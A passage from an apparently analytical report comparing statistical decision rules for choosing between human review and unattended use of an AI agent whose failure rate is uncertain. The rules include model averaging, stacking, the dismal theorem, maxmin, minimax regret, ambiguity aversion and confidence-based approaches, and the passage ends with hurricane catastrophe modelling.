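The average depends most on whichever model predicts the most failures, and this effect grows as failures become rarer. Suppose the operator knew only the agent's 50% horizon, so that the constant-hazard exponential was also plausible. The operator might then give the exponential and the Weibull equal weight. For one-minute tasks, the exponential predicts a failure rate of 0.12% and the Weibull predicts 1.48%. The average is 0.80%, and 93% of it comes from the Weibull. For one-second tasks, the Weibull's share is over 98%.

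When one model's prediction is far above the rest, the average is close to that model's weight times its prediction. Suppose one model predicts a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure and another, with a weight of 1%, predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance. The average is then about one in 100,000. Halving the second model's weight would halve the average, while improving the first model would barely change it. For very rare failures, the operator therefore needs an accurate weight for a model they consider unlikely, and typical test results do little to provide one.

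The effect is weaker for the log-logistic and the Weibull because their predictions separate slowly. With equal weights, the Weibull's share of the average is 62% for one-minute tasks and 70% for five-second tasks.

### The case for averaging

Choosing one curve and ignoring the other would be worse in at least one respect, because it would hide the uncertainty about which curve is right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, argue that analysts who select a model and proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident and make riskier decisions than they think. Kass and Raftery describe a study of Irish schooling in which the data barely distinguished between several formulas linking pupils' backgrounds to their chances of staying in school. The formulas gave very different results, and Kass and Raftery considered it essential to account for this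 uncertainty. Similarly, an operator who picked the log-logistic for the illustrative agent would report 0.91% with no sign that 1.48% was about as credible.

Averaging is also coherent. It gives the operator one probability for each outcome to use in the cost comparison, and a rule for revising that probability as results arrive. Each candidate affects the average in proportion to its weight, so an implausible one changes it little. If somebody proposes a third curve with a 10% failure rate and the operator gives it a weight of one in a thousand, the average rises only from 1.19% to 1.20%. A rule based only on the worst candidate would forbid unattended use however small that weight was.

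Averaging has a good but not dramatic predictive record. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a result that averaged predictions do better than a single model's under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In one of Hoeting and colleagues' medical examples, 81% of the patients whom averaging put in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% and 72% of those put there by two methods that each picked a single model. The statistician David Draper, commenting on the paper, called the result "hardly a rousing victory" and noted that the margins of error were 5 or 6 percentage points.

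### Objections to the average

The weights come mostly from data about typical performance, which barely distinguish the curves. If neither curve is exactly right, a lot of data on long tasks will shift the weight to the curve that fits long tasks better, even though it may predict performance on short tasks less accurately.

The true model may also be missing from the list of candidates. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that Bayesian model averaging suits cases where one of the candidates is the true model. Otherwise, as data accumulate, it puts all the weight on the candidate closest to the truth. The averaged rate also always falls within the range of the candidates' rates. For the illustrative agent, the average of the two curves would still be 0.91% if the agent completed a million one-minute tasks without a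 failure, and 1.48% if it failed on a tenth of them.

Another objection to averaging is that it hides disagreement. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, a paper on policy decisions that rely on many scientific models (mainly hurricane models), points out that very different sets of predictions can have the same average. A rate of 1.19% could come from two models that agree on 1.19%, or from one at 0.1% and another at 2.3%. An operator who minimises expected cost must treat these cases alike. But uncertainty about which curve is right affects every task at once, so it doesn't even out over many tasks. Over a million tasks, unattended use saves 45,000 units on average, but the operator saves about 270,000 if the log-logistic is right and loses about 180,000 if the Weibull is.

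A company that could easily absorb the loss has no obvious reason to care about this spread, but it matters more to a company that couldn't, or to a regulator deciding whether to ask for more tests before deployment. Any report of the averaged rate should therefore include the separate predictions behind it.

### Ways to repair the average

A prior sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different prior weights. Raising the log-logistic's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the averaged rate from 1.31% to 1.08%. The break-even weight of 0.40 is the most useful figure to report, because readers can then decide whether they trust the log-logistic that much. The analysis should also vary the priors on each curve's parameters. Yao and colleagues show that making an already vague prior ten times wider can cut a model's posterior probability to about a tenth, even though the fitted curve barely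 changes. For the illustrative agent, making a vague prior on the log-logistic's slope 50% wider would reverse the verdict.

Yao and colleagues would ideally replace separate candidates with a larger model that contains them all. One such model for the illustrative agent has the success curve

$$S(t) = \left(1 + \frac{a\,t^{c}}{m}\right)^{-m}$$

which is the log-logistic when $m = 1$ and approaches the Weibull as $m$ grows. It includes everything in between, and more optimistic curves too. With $m = 0.5$, a curve through the agent's 50% and 80% horizons gives a one-minute failure rate of 0.51%. But two horizons can't determine three parameters, so the operator now needs a prior on $m$ instead of a prior on the two curves.

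When such a model is too hard to build, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking. It chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible on data left out of the fit:

$$\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that the agent's true failure rate on one-minute tasks is 1.2%, which neither curve predicts. With enough one-minute results, Bayesian model averaging would settle on the Weibull, which is slightly the closer of the two by its measure of distance, and would report 1.48%. Stacking would mix the curves to reach 1.2% and correctly allow unattended use.

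Stacking can't make up for missing data, though. If the operator has results only at 91 minutes and 10 hours, every choice of weights scores the same, so stacking can't select one. The choice of score also matters. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes the popular Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, as nearly useless for comparing forecasts of rare events. The theoretical support for stacking is also incomplete. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking in Bayesian terms when a true model exists outside the list, but not when nobody can specify that model, which is probably the case for failures of AI agents.

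An explicit catch-all gives some weight to the possibility that every candidate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed the idea for catastrophic risks. Let $r$ be a report's estimate of the risk, $f$ the chance that the report's argument is flawed, and $g$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,g$$

In their example, $r$ is one in a billion, and $f$ and $g$ are both one in a thousand. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Their guess about flaws is reasonable. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do.

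A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This argument is weaker for a moderate threshold such as 1.25%, where the truth could easily be on either side of the estimate. A catch-all can still matter there. If the illustrative operator gives it a weight of 10%, unattended use is worthwhile only if the agent's failure rate under the catch-all is below about 1.8%. If that failure rate is 10%, a weight of 0.7% is enough to reverse the decision. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but leaving out the catch-all gives it a weight of zero, which is harder to defend.

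### The dismal theorem

An average of failure rates is finite because no failure rate exceeds 100%. But the threshold $c/H$ depends on the average harm $H$ from a failure, and that harm has no upper limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that such an average can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. If $Y$ is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, this amount is proportional to the expected value of $e^{-\eta Y}$, where $\eta$ measures how sharply the value of an extra unit rises as people become poorer. The amount is finite if $Y$ has a normal distribution with a known spread. But if people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, averaging over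 its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has much fatter tails. After about ten observations, the probability of a result at least six estimated standard deviations below the mean is about one in 15,000, compared with one in a billion under the normal distribution.

In a fat tail like this, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that size. The exponential rise outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Weitzman proved this for a wide range of starting distributions and for any finite amount of data. Averaging over models has the same weakness, because if one candidate implies infinite expected harm, the average is infinite however little weight that candidate has.

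An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the worst loss, as Weitzman did. But the answer then depends on the cap. Suppose that the chance of a failure causing more than $x$ units of harm is $1/\sqrt{x}$, for $x$ above 1:

| Cap on harm from one failure | Average harm | Threshold if review costs 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,640 units | 80 units | 1.25% |
| 1 million units | 2,000 units | 0.05% |
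| 1 billion units | 63,000 units | 0.0016% |

Ordinary failures look the same in all three rows. Even if this severity model had only 1% of the weight and a model with an average harm of 80 units had the other 99%, the billion-unit cap would lower the threshold from 1.25% to 0.14%.

### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to loss. The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption would commit society to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance that it would hit. Nordhaus examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough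 for the theorem to apply.

Nordhaus also notes that the theorem contains no policy choice. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best. The case for reviewing an AI agent's work therefore depends on the harm that review would prevent. A disaster that a reviewer would miss shouldn't count against unattended use, though it may count against using the agent at all.

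*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups and finds only one robust. Critics who call the theorem irrelevant to policy assume that society can transfer a guaranteed amount of consumption to the future. If a policy only makes bad outcomes less likely, the expected loss can still be infinite. When damages grow as the square of warming and the temperature distribution falls off as the inverse square, this happens whenever $\eta$ is above 1.5, and Weitzman considered 2 plausible. Millner was also unpersuaded by criticisms of the fat tail. The robust criticism concerns how the theorem values extreme losses. Other reasonable formulas give finite answers that depend little on the tail, but they require someone to decide how bad a catastrophe is, which is partly an ethical question.

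Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that the basic ideas mattered far more than the technicalities. Those ideas still hold despite the objections, since a finite answer that depends on an arbitrary cap is little better than an infinite one. Weitzman (2009) accepted one legitimate solution, which is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. The operator of an AI agent can often create such a limit. If the agent can reach only one database, and the operator keeps backups the agent can't access, the worst loss is roughly the cost of restoring that database. An agent with open access to the internet and to other organisations' systems has no comparable limit, so any average harm calculated for it will depend heavily on the assumed worst case.

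## Worst-case, regret and stakes-sensitive rules

To average the candidate models, an operator has to assign each one a probability, or weight. For the illustrative agent, unattended use is cheaper on average only if the log-logistic curve has a weight of at least 0.40, and the operator's data don't show whether its weight should be that high. Economists use the word ambiguity for situations like this, where the evidence doesn't fix a single probability for an outcome. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys research on making decisions without one. Some of the rules economists have proposed need no weights, while others keep the weights and add a penalty for disagreement between the models.

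The table shows what each of the operator's options costs per 1,000 one-minute tasks. An option's regret under a curve is how much more it costs than the cheapest option under that curve.

| Option | Cost if log-logistic is right | Cost if Weibull is right | Regret if log-logistic is right | Regret if Weibull is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended use | 725 | 1,185 | 0 | 185 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 275 | 0 |
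| Review of a random 40% | 835 | 1,111 | 110 | 111 |

No option in the table is cheapest under both curves. If one were, the operator could choose it without any special rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. Such an option is worth looking for before arguing about rules. For instance, if the 10% of tasks that the agent flagged as doubtful contained half of its failures, reviewing only those would cost about 460 or 690 units, depending on the curve, which is less than any option in the table costs under the same curve.

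### Choosing by the worst case

The best-known rule for ambiguity grew out of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this preference, because if that probability were below 50%, the probability of drawing red would be above 50%.

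Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference with the maxmin rule. A person considers a whole set of probabilities for the second urn and judges each bet by the least favourable one. If $C$ is the set, $u(f)$ is the value of what action $f$ leads to, and $E_P$ is the expected value under probability $P$, the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

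$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

For the illustrative agent, unattended use has a worst-case cost of 1,185 units and full review costs 1,000, so the operator reviews everything. Reviewing only some tasks doesn't lower the worst-case cost, because each unreviewed task raises the total under the Weibull model.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are standard, such as ranking options consistently. A less standard one, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. In the urn example, a person who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies all the conditions chooses as if following the maxmin rule for some set $C$. But $C$ comes from the person's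 choices, so the theorem doesn't determine which failure models an operator should include in it.

This gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list. Suppose an uncaught failure cost 60 units instead of 80. The limit on the failure rate would be 1.67%, and the agent would meet it under both curves. If somebody added a Weibull curve with an extra 0.5% chance of failure on every task, however easy, the highest predicted rate would be 1.97% and the operator would have to review everything. This would be true however implausible the extra curve was, because the rule requires review if any model on the list predicts a rate above the limit.

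A worst-case rule can rule out almost anything if the list of possibilities is long enough. The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes a manufacturer of paper napkins who doesn't know how the public will react to different levels of quality. Under a strict worst-case rule, the manufacturer would leave the napkin business. Similarly, according to *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, applying worst-case rules to a large set of hurricane models could prevent much of today's hurricane insurance from being sold. But the rule compares the worst cases of all the options, including inaction, so it favours inaction only if inaction has the mildest worst case. A hospital that rejects an AI agent because the agent might make errors should also count the errors of the overworked staff who would do the job instead.

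Savage's main objection to minimising the worst-case loss was that the rule can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone suspects their old ladder is defective. A new one costs 1 unit, an injury from a defective ladder is a loss of 10, and using a sound ladder is a gain of 1. A person who follows the rule throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest it is sound. Savage called the rule "utterly untenable for statistics" for this reason.

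The illustrative operator could end up in the same position. Suppose it could test the agent on 2,300 one-minute tasks and stop reviewing only if the results reject the Weibull. If the Weibull is right, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so later work costs an average of 1,009 units per 1,000 tasks. If the log-logistic is right, the test has an 80% chance of rejecting the Weibull, and later work costs an average of 780. Full review always costs 1,000, so a worst-case rule would choose it over the test. The operator would then give up an expected saving of 220 units if the log-logistic is right to avoid an expected loss of 9 if the Weibull is right.

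An operator can avoid this by using the test results to reject models and applying the maxmin rule only to those that remain. This is sensible, but the rule can then favour full review before the test and unattended use afterwards, even if the test goes exactly as hoped. The operator also needs a standard for rejecting models, which the maxmin rule doesn't supply.

A milder rule gives some weight to the best case as well. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, describes this rule, known as alpha-maximin, as a "pessimism"-weighted average of the lowest and highest expected benefits. With a pessimism weight of $a$, the value of an action is

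$$a \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] + (1-a) \max_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

The rule then assigns unattended use a cost of $725 + 460a$ units, so the operator chooses review once $a$ is above about 0.60. With only two curves, the rule is the same as averaging them with a weight of $a$ on the Weibull. With a hundred candidate models, the operator would consider only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic, even if the other 98 agreed closely.

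### Minimising the largest regret

Savage proposed minimising regret instead of the worst result. If $I(f;i)$ is the expected income from action $f$ when model $i$ is right, the regret is

$$L(f;i) = \max_{f'} I(f';i) - I(f;i)$$

and the minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest. The largest regret is 185 units for unattended use and 275 for full review, so an operator who has to choose between these two leaves the agent unattended.

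The operator can lower the maximum regret by reviewing a random share $r$ of the tasks. The regret is then $275r$ if the log-logistic is right and $185(1-r)$ if the Weibull is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $r = 0.40$, where the regret is about 111 units. Savage allowed for such mixtures, and suggested tossing a coin to choose between two library books. Mixing is easier to justify for an agent that does thousands of small tasks than for a single decision, such as whether to release a model, which would then be left to chance.

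In the choice between unattended use and full review, the rule always gives the same answer as averaging over the two curves with equal weights, even though it doesn't explicitly assign them probabilities. The operator compares how far unattended use exceeds 1,000 units under one curve with how far it falls below 1,000 under the other, which is the same as checking whether the midpoint is above or below 1,000. An operator who believes the Weibull is much more likely therefore has a good reason to reject the rule's answer.

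Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose a supplier offers a warranty on unattended use that costs 1,285 units per 1,000 tasks and pays 106 units for each failure. The total cost with the warranty would be about 1,050 units if the log-logistic model is right and 900 if the Weibull model is right. The warranty's largest regret is 325, so the operator wouldn't buy it. But it lowers the minimum cost under the Weibull model to 900, which raises the largest regret of unattended use from 185 to 285. The largest regret of full review is still 275, so the offer makes the operator switch from unattended use to full review, even though the operator rejects the warranty.

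Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the behaviour to a customer switching to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Savage agrees that a rule with this property can't be picking out the best option, but defends it as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. Before calculating any regrets, an operator can reduce the problem by excluding options that nobody would consider buying.

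Minimising the largest expected loss can be a poor rule, even as a rule of thumb. Savage gives the example of estimating how often an event occurs from 100,000 observations. The estimate that minimises the largest expected squared error improves on the observed percentage by only 0.64% when the true rate is one half, and does worse once the true rate is 0.04 or more away from one half.

Savage found the rule most acceptable when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the regrets of other serious options. A regret of 111 units isn't especially small next to 185, but testing can reduce it. If the operator tests 230 one-minute tasks and allows unattended use after at most two failures, the largest regret falls to about 95 units. With 2,300 tasks and at most 27 failures, it falls to about 23. These figures leave out the cost of the tests, which matters less when the decision covers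 more work.

Minimax regret therefore uses evidence that a worst-case rule would ignore, at least in this case. Giovanni Parmigiani later found relevant experiments that a person following minimax regret would never pay for. Sadler (2015) concluded that minimax regret withstands this criticism better than it first appears to.

Savage also applied the minimax regret rule to groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each member calculates the regret for every action, and the group chooses the action whose largest regret across members is smallest. This might suit a safety board in which some members believe the log-logistic and others the Weibull, because no member has to accept what they would consider a serious mistake. But Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or nine. Members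 could also exaggerate their views to influence the result. And as with the maxmin rule, the result depends on who decides which opinions are reasonable enough to count.

### Adding a charge for disagreement

An operator who is willing to weight the models can still be more cautious than averaging would require. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed choosing the action with the highest value of

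$$E_\mu\big[\varphi\big(E_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

The inner expectation is the action's expected value if model $\pi$ is right. The function $\varphi$ transforms each of these values, and the outer expectation averages the results over the models with weights $\mu$. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If it curves downwards, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large good result under another.

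Klibanoff and colleagues objected that the maxmin rule combines what a person knows with how cautious that person is. If one operator uses a larger set of models than another, the reason could be weaker evidence or a greater dislike of ambiguity, and an observer can't tell which from the set alone. In the rule Klibanoff and colleagues proposed, the weights represent the evidence and the curvature of $\varphi$ represents the caution. This separation is useful when an evaluation team supplies the evidence and a board or regulator decides how much caution to apply.

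For a constant degree of ambiguity aversion, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the form $\varphi(x) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha x}$. If value is simply the negative of cost, an action that costs $C_k$ under model $k$, which has weight $w_k$, counts as costing

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \sum_k w_k\, e^{\alpha C_k}$$

With equal weights on the two curves, this gives the following results for 1,000 tasks:

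| Aversion parameter $\alpha$ | Adjusted cost of unattended use | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 955 | Unattended use |
| 0.001 | 981 | Unattended use |
| 0.002 | 1,006 | Full review |
| 0.01 | 1,117 | Full review |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 1,185 | Full review |

The choice switches to review when aversion to ambiguity exceeds about 0.00175. Few managers could say whether theirs does, but they could say how much they would pay to remove the uncertainty about which curve is right. Unattended use costs 955 units on average, 45 less than review. An operator who would pay more than 45 units to make that cost a definite 955 should choose review.

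The parameter also has to refer to a stated amount of work. An operator with $\alpha = 0.001$ leaves the agent unattended if the decision covers 1,000 tasks but reviews everything if it covers 2,000. This change is reasonable because doubling the work doubles the gap between the possible totals. By contrast, the maxmin and minimax regret rules give the same answer for a thousand tasks as for a million.

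The smooth rule still needs weights, and the result is sensitive to them. To justify unattended use, the log-logistic needs a weight of 0.40 under averaging, 0.46 when $\alpha$ is 0.001, and 0.51 when $\alpha$ is 0.002. The extra parameter doesn't help an operator who can't defend any weight in that range.

The weights are easier to interpret if evidence could show which model is right. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a foundation for the smooth rule and studies the case in which the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. The operator in the example is in this position only if one of the two curves is right and one-minute tasks are available for testing.

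Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a related approach for economists who have one preferred model but don't fully trust it. The decision-maker considers all the alternatives to the preferred model and looks for the worst, but counts an alternative for less the further it is from the preferred model. If $P$ is the preferred model and $Q$ is an alternative, the value of an action is

$$\min_{Q}\big\{E_Q[u(f)] + \theta\, R(Q \,\|\, P)\big\}$$

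Here $R$ is the relative entropy, which measures how easily data could distinguish $Q$ from $P$, and $\theta$ is the size of the penalty. A large $\theta$ means the decision-maker mostly trusts the preferred model, and a small $\theta$ brings the rule close to maxmin.

If $P$ is the equal mixture of the two curves and the operator considers only other mixtures of them, the formula gives the same results as the exponential smooth rule with $\theta = 1/\alpha$. At $\theta = 500$, the worst mixture has 72% of its weight on the Weibull. It costs 1,054 units, and subtracting a penalty of 48 leaves 1,006, so the operator chooses review.

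The penalised rule is more useful when the operator has only one curve. Suppose the operator prefers the log-logistic, which predicts a failure rate of 0.91%, and hasn't thought of the Weibull. Review becomes the cheaper option if the true rate is above 1.25%. If the true rate were 1.25%, the results of 230 one-minute tasks would typically favour it over 0.91% by odds of only about 1.15 to 1. Hansen and Sargent recommend guarding against alternatives that the available data can't readily distinguish from the preferred model, and a failure rate of 1.25% is one of these. An operator who followed this advice would choose review without having to name a rival curve. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines this concern that a model may be wrong with aversion to ambiguity between several models.

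### Letting the stakes decide which models count

Bradley argues that theories of ambiguity have paid surprisingly little attention to the size of the set of probability models. A small set supports a precise decision, but that decision may turn out badly if the truth lies outside the set. Enlarging the set makes the decision safer but may leave only very cautious options. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer has three curves showing its chance of losses of various sizes. To keep its chance of ruin below 0.2% on all three curves, it must hold about $10 million. If it relied on just one of them, it would hold $8 million.

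The confidence approach, which the decision theorist Brian Hill developed and Bradley and others extended, ties the size of the set to the importance of the decision. It works in five steps:

1. Arrange the possible failure rates in nested sets, from a single best estimate to a wide range. Confidence can only rise or stay the same as the range widens, because a wider range includes everything in a narrower one.
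2. Group the sets into a few levels of confidence, such as low, medium and high. The level should depend on the quality and amount of evidence, so a range that rests on guesswork might merit only low confidence however wide it is.
3. Rate the stakes of the decision, for example from 0 to 1 according to the worst possible outcome.
4. Use a cautiousness function, which the organisation has chosen beforehand, to find the level of confidence that those stakes require.
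5. Take the narrowest set at that level and apply a rule such as maxmin to it.

Bradley distinguishes the balance of evidence, which determines the best estimate, from the weight of evidence, which determines how much confidence that estimate deserves. An agent that fails 2 of 200 independent tasks and one that fails 100 of 10,000 both have an estimated failure rate of 1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6% for the first agent and from 0.8% to 1.2% for the second. An operator who needs high confidence that the failure rate is below 1.25% could leave only the second agent unattended.

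*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* illustrates the approach with a simplified insurance contract. An insurer will pay $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a particular year. It must keep the full $100,000 available, and the cost of this capital is 5%, or $5,000. If $p$ is the probability of a strike, the minimum price is therefore

$$\$5{,}000 + p \times \$100{,}000$$

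Ten invented models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%. Their average, weighted by how well they predicted past hurricanes, is 0.72%, which gives a minimum price of $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes add a safety margin. Doubling the probability, a crude way to do this, raises the price to $6,440.

To apply the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70%, and adds the others in order of score. It assigns low confidence to the range from the first four models and medium confidence to the range from the first five. It initially plans to require eight models for high confidence. But the eighth was built for a different region, so the insurer requires nine instead, to avoid letting a decision depend on a model that the experts doubt.

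| Confidence level | Narrowest range | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.68% to 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High | 0.61% to 0.91% | $5,910 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, but nobody's life depends on it, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75. Its cautiousness function requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9. The maxmin rule then uses the top of the medium-confidence range, 0.76%, which gives a minimum price of $5,760.

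The $40 difference from averaging is small mainly because the whole cost of capital falls on one contract. If the insurer spread that cost over 20 contracts, the minimum prices would be $970 from averaging, $1,010 from the confidence approach and $1,690 from doubling. The confidence approach isn't always more cautious than averaging, since its low-confidence price is $20 lower.

Doubling gives a probability of 1.44%, well above the highest estimate from the ten models, which is why *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* treats much of the safety margin as unjustified caution. That criticism assumes that the true probability lies within the range of the ten estimates. If all the models leave out something important, a margin above the highest estimate could be reasonable, although doubling would still be an arbitrary way to set it. The example shows how the method works, but because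 its numbers are invented, it isn't evidence that an insurer would do better by using the method.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes autonomy

The illustrative agent's two curves fit its results equally well, so neither is an obvious starting point. The operator could start from their average, include both curves at medium confidence, and add less familiar possibilities at high confidence. One such possibility is a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If the agent's failure rate were the same for all tasks between two and 30 minutes long, and fell like the log-logistic curve for shorter tasks, it would fail on about 6% of one-minute tasks.

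| Decision | Confidence required | Failure rates considered | Highest cost of unattended use per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of 1,000 tasks | Low | 1.19% | 955 |
| A year's work of a million tasks | Medium | 0.91% to 1.48% | 1,185 |
| Work in which the failures could close the company | High | 0.91% to 6% | 5,000 |

If review costs 1,000 units, the operator would run the trial unattended but review the work in the other two cases. Each failure costs 80 units in every row, so the decision changes only because the operator requires more confidence as the stakes rise. A failure in the last row would normally cost more than 80 units, which would strengthen the case for review.

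More evidence can change these answers. Suppose the operator tests the agent on 5,800 different one-minute tasks and it fails 53, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.2% for its failure rate. If the tasks are representative of the real work, the operator no longer needs the curves and could use this interval as the high-confidence range. The agent could then do a year's work unattended, even under the maxmin rule. The confidence approach avoids the problem with Savage's ladder here because new evidence narrows the set.

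The approach can be as restrictive as plain maxmin when the evidence is poor. If nobody can rank the models or defend a central estimate, *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* allows only low confidence even in the widest range the models give. A high-stakes decision then requires an even wider range, in the extreme case from 0% to 100%, so the operator can't leave the agent unattended. This is reasonable for irreversible actions, but for routine work it would be a reason to run a small trial.

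The stakes and the required confidence are judgements, and small changes in them can reverse a decision. In the hurricane example, the minimum price jumps from $5,760 to $5,910 when the stakes pass 0.9. An AI company that wanted to deploy could rate the stakes slightly lower, or split a million-task deployment into a thousand decisions about 1,000 tasks each and treat each as a low-stakes trial. The organisation can prevent such splitting by rating together the stakes of all the work that depends on the same uncertain curve, because all thousand batches lose money if the Weibull is right.

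Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, suggest dividing the judgements among different people. In an insurance company, the scientists would construct the ranges, senior managers would decide how to measure stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty would determine the cautiousness function. In an AI company, these roles might go to the evaluation team, the risk managers and the board. This would make it harder for one team to adjust all the judgements to get the answer it wants, although the judgements still wouldn't be objective. The organisation would also use the same scale for every decision, so changing the rules to suit one agent would affect the others.

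Bradley's version for insurers combines a limit on the probability of ruin with how confident the insurer must be of meeting it. A reliability threshold could take the same form, such as medium confidence that the failure rate is below 1.25%. Without a required confidence level, the operator in the example could use the log-logistic to claim that it meets the limit, and a critic could use the Weibull to dispute the claim.

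### Matching the rule to the decision

The choice of rule matters only when an uncaught failure does between about 68 and 110 units of harm, since outside that range both curves favour the same option. Within it, the maxmin rule always leads to review. Equal-weight averaging and minimax regret both switch from unattended use to full review at about 84 units. The assumed harm of 80 units is close to that point, so an operator using either of these two rules should check the harm estimate before relying on the result.

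Averaging suits a decision that covers a modest amount of work, where the organisation can defend its weights and absorb the loss if the less favourable model is right. The smooth rule is better when the organisation can defend its weights but the loss could be large enough to harm it. The smooth rule also suits an organisation that wants to apply the same degree of caution to deployments of different sizes. The penalised rule suits a team with one well-tested model and a general worry that it has missed something.

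Minimax regret is most useful when the organisation can't agree on weights, when too much caution and too little can both cause large losses, and when it can review a share of the work. It is less suitable when the options are still changing or when a possible mistake is irreversible. A regret of 275 units counts the same whether it comes from unnecessary reviews or lost medical records, unless the operator has already assigned a much higher loss to the records.

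The maxmin rule is best for failures the organisation couldn't recover from, provided the set includes only well-supported models. For an organisation that makes many decisions about autonomy, the confidence approach seems the best of these rules, because it reserves that caution for the decisions that need it. An organisation with a single agent and two candidate curves may find it simpler to calculate the loss under each curve and decide whether it could withstand the larger one.

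## How catastrophe modellers report disagreement in the tail

Insurers have had to base decisions on conflicting models of rare events since the 1990s. Companies that insure buildings against hurricanes usually buy loss estimates from specialist vendors, who often disagree about the largest losses. Some of the insurers' ways of reporting this disagreement would also work for AI failure rates, but others hide the disagreement.

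### From storms to an exceedance curve

A catastrophe model has four stages, according to *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. The hazard stage simulates many possible hurricanes and estimates how often each would occur. The damage stage estimates what wind and water would do to each type of building. The exposure stage applies insurance policy terms, such as deductibles and limits. The financial stage calculates the insurer's losses.

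The result is an exceedance curve. If $L$ is the insurer's total loss in a year, the curve gives $P(L > x)$ for every amount $x$. The return period is the reciprocal of that probability, so a 1-in-50-year loss has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. In a simulation of 10,000 years, that loss is roughly the 200th largest annual total. Insurers also use the average annual loss, which is the mean of $L$ over all simulated years.

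Catastrophe models became common after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992 and several insurers failed. Dietz and Niehörster explain in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (2020) that the failed companies had relied on loss data from the previous two decades, which were unusually quiet. About 1.5 intense hurricanes a year formed in the Atlantic between 1971 and 1991, compared with 2.2 a year over the longer period from 1944.

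The UK regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of insolvency to at most once in 200 years, but usable data on hurricane frequency cover at most about 120 years. A loss that occurs once in 200 years on average has a 55% chance of never appearing in a 120-year record. Simulating thousands of years doesn't solve this problem, because modellers base the simulated storms on the same record.

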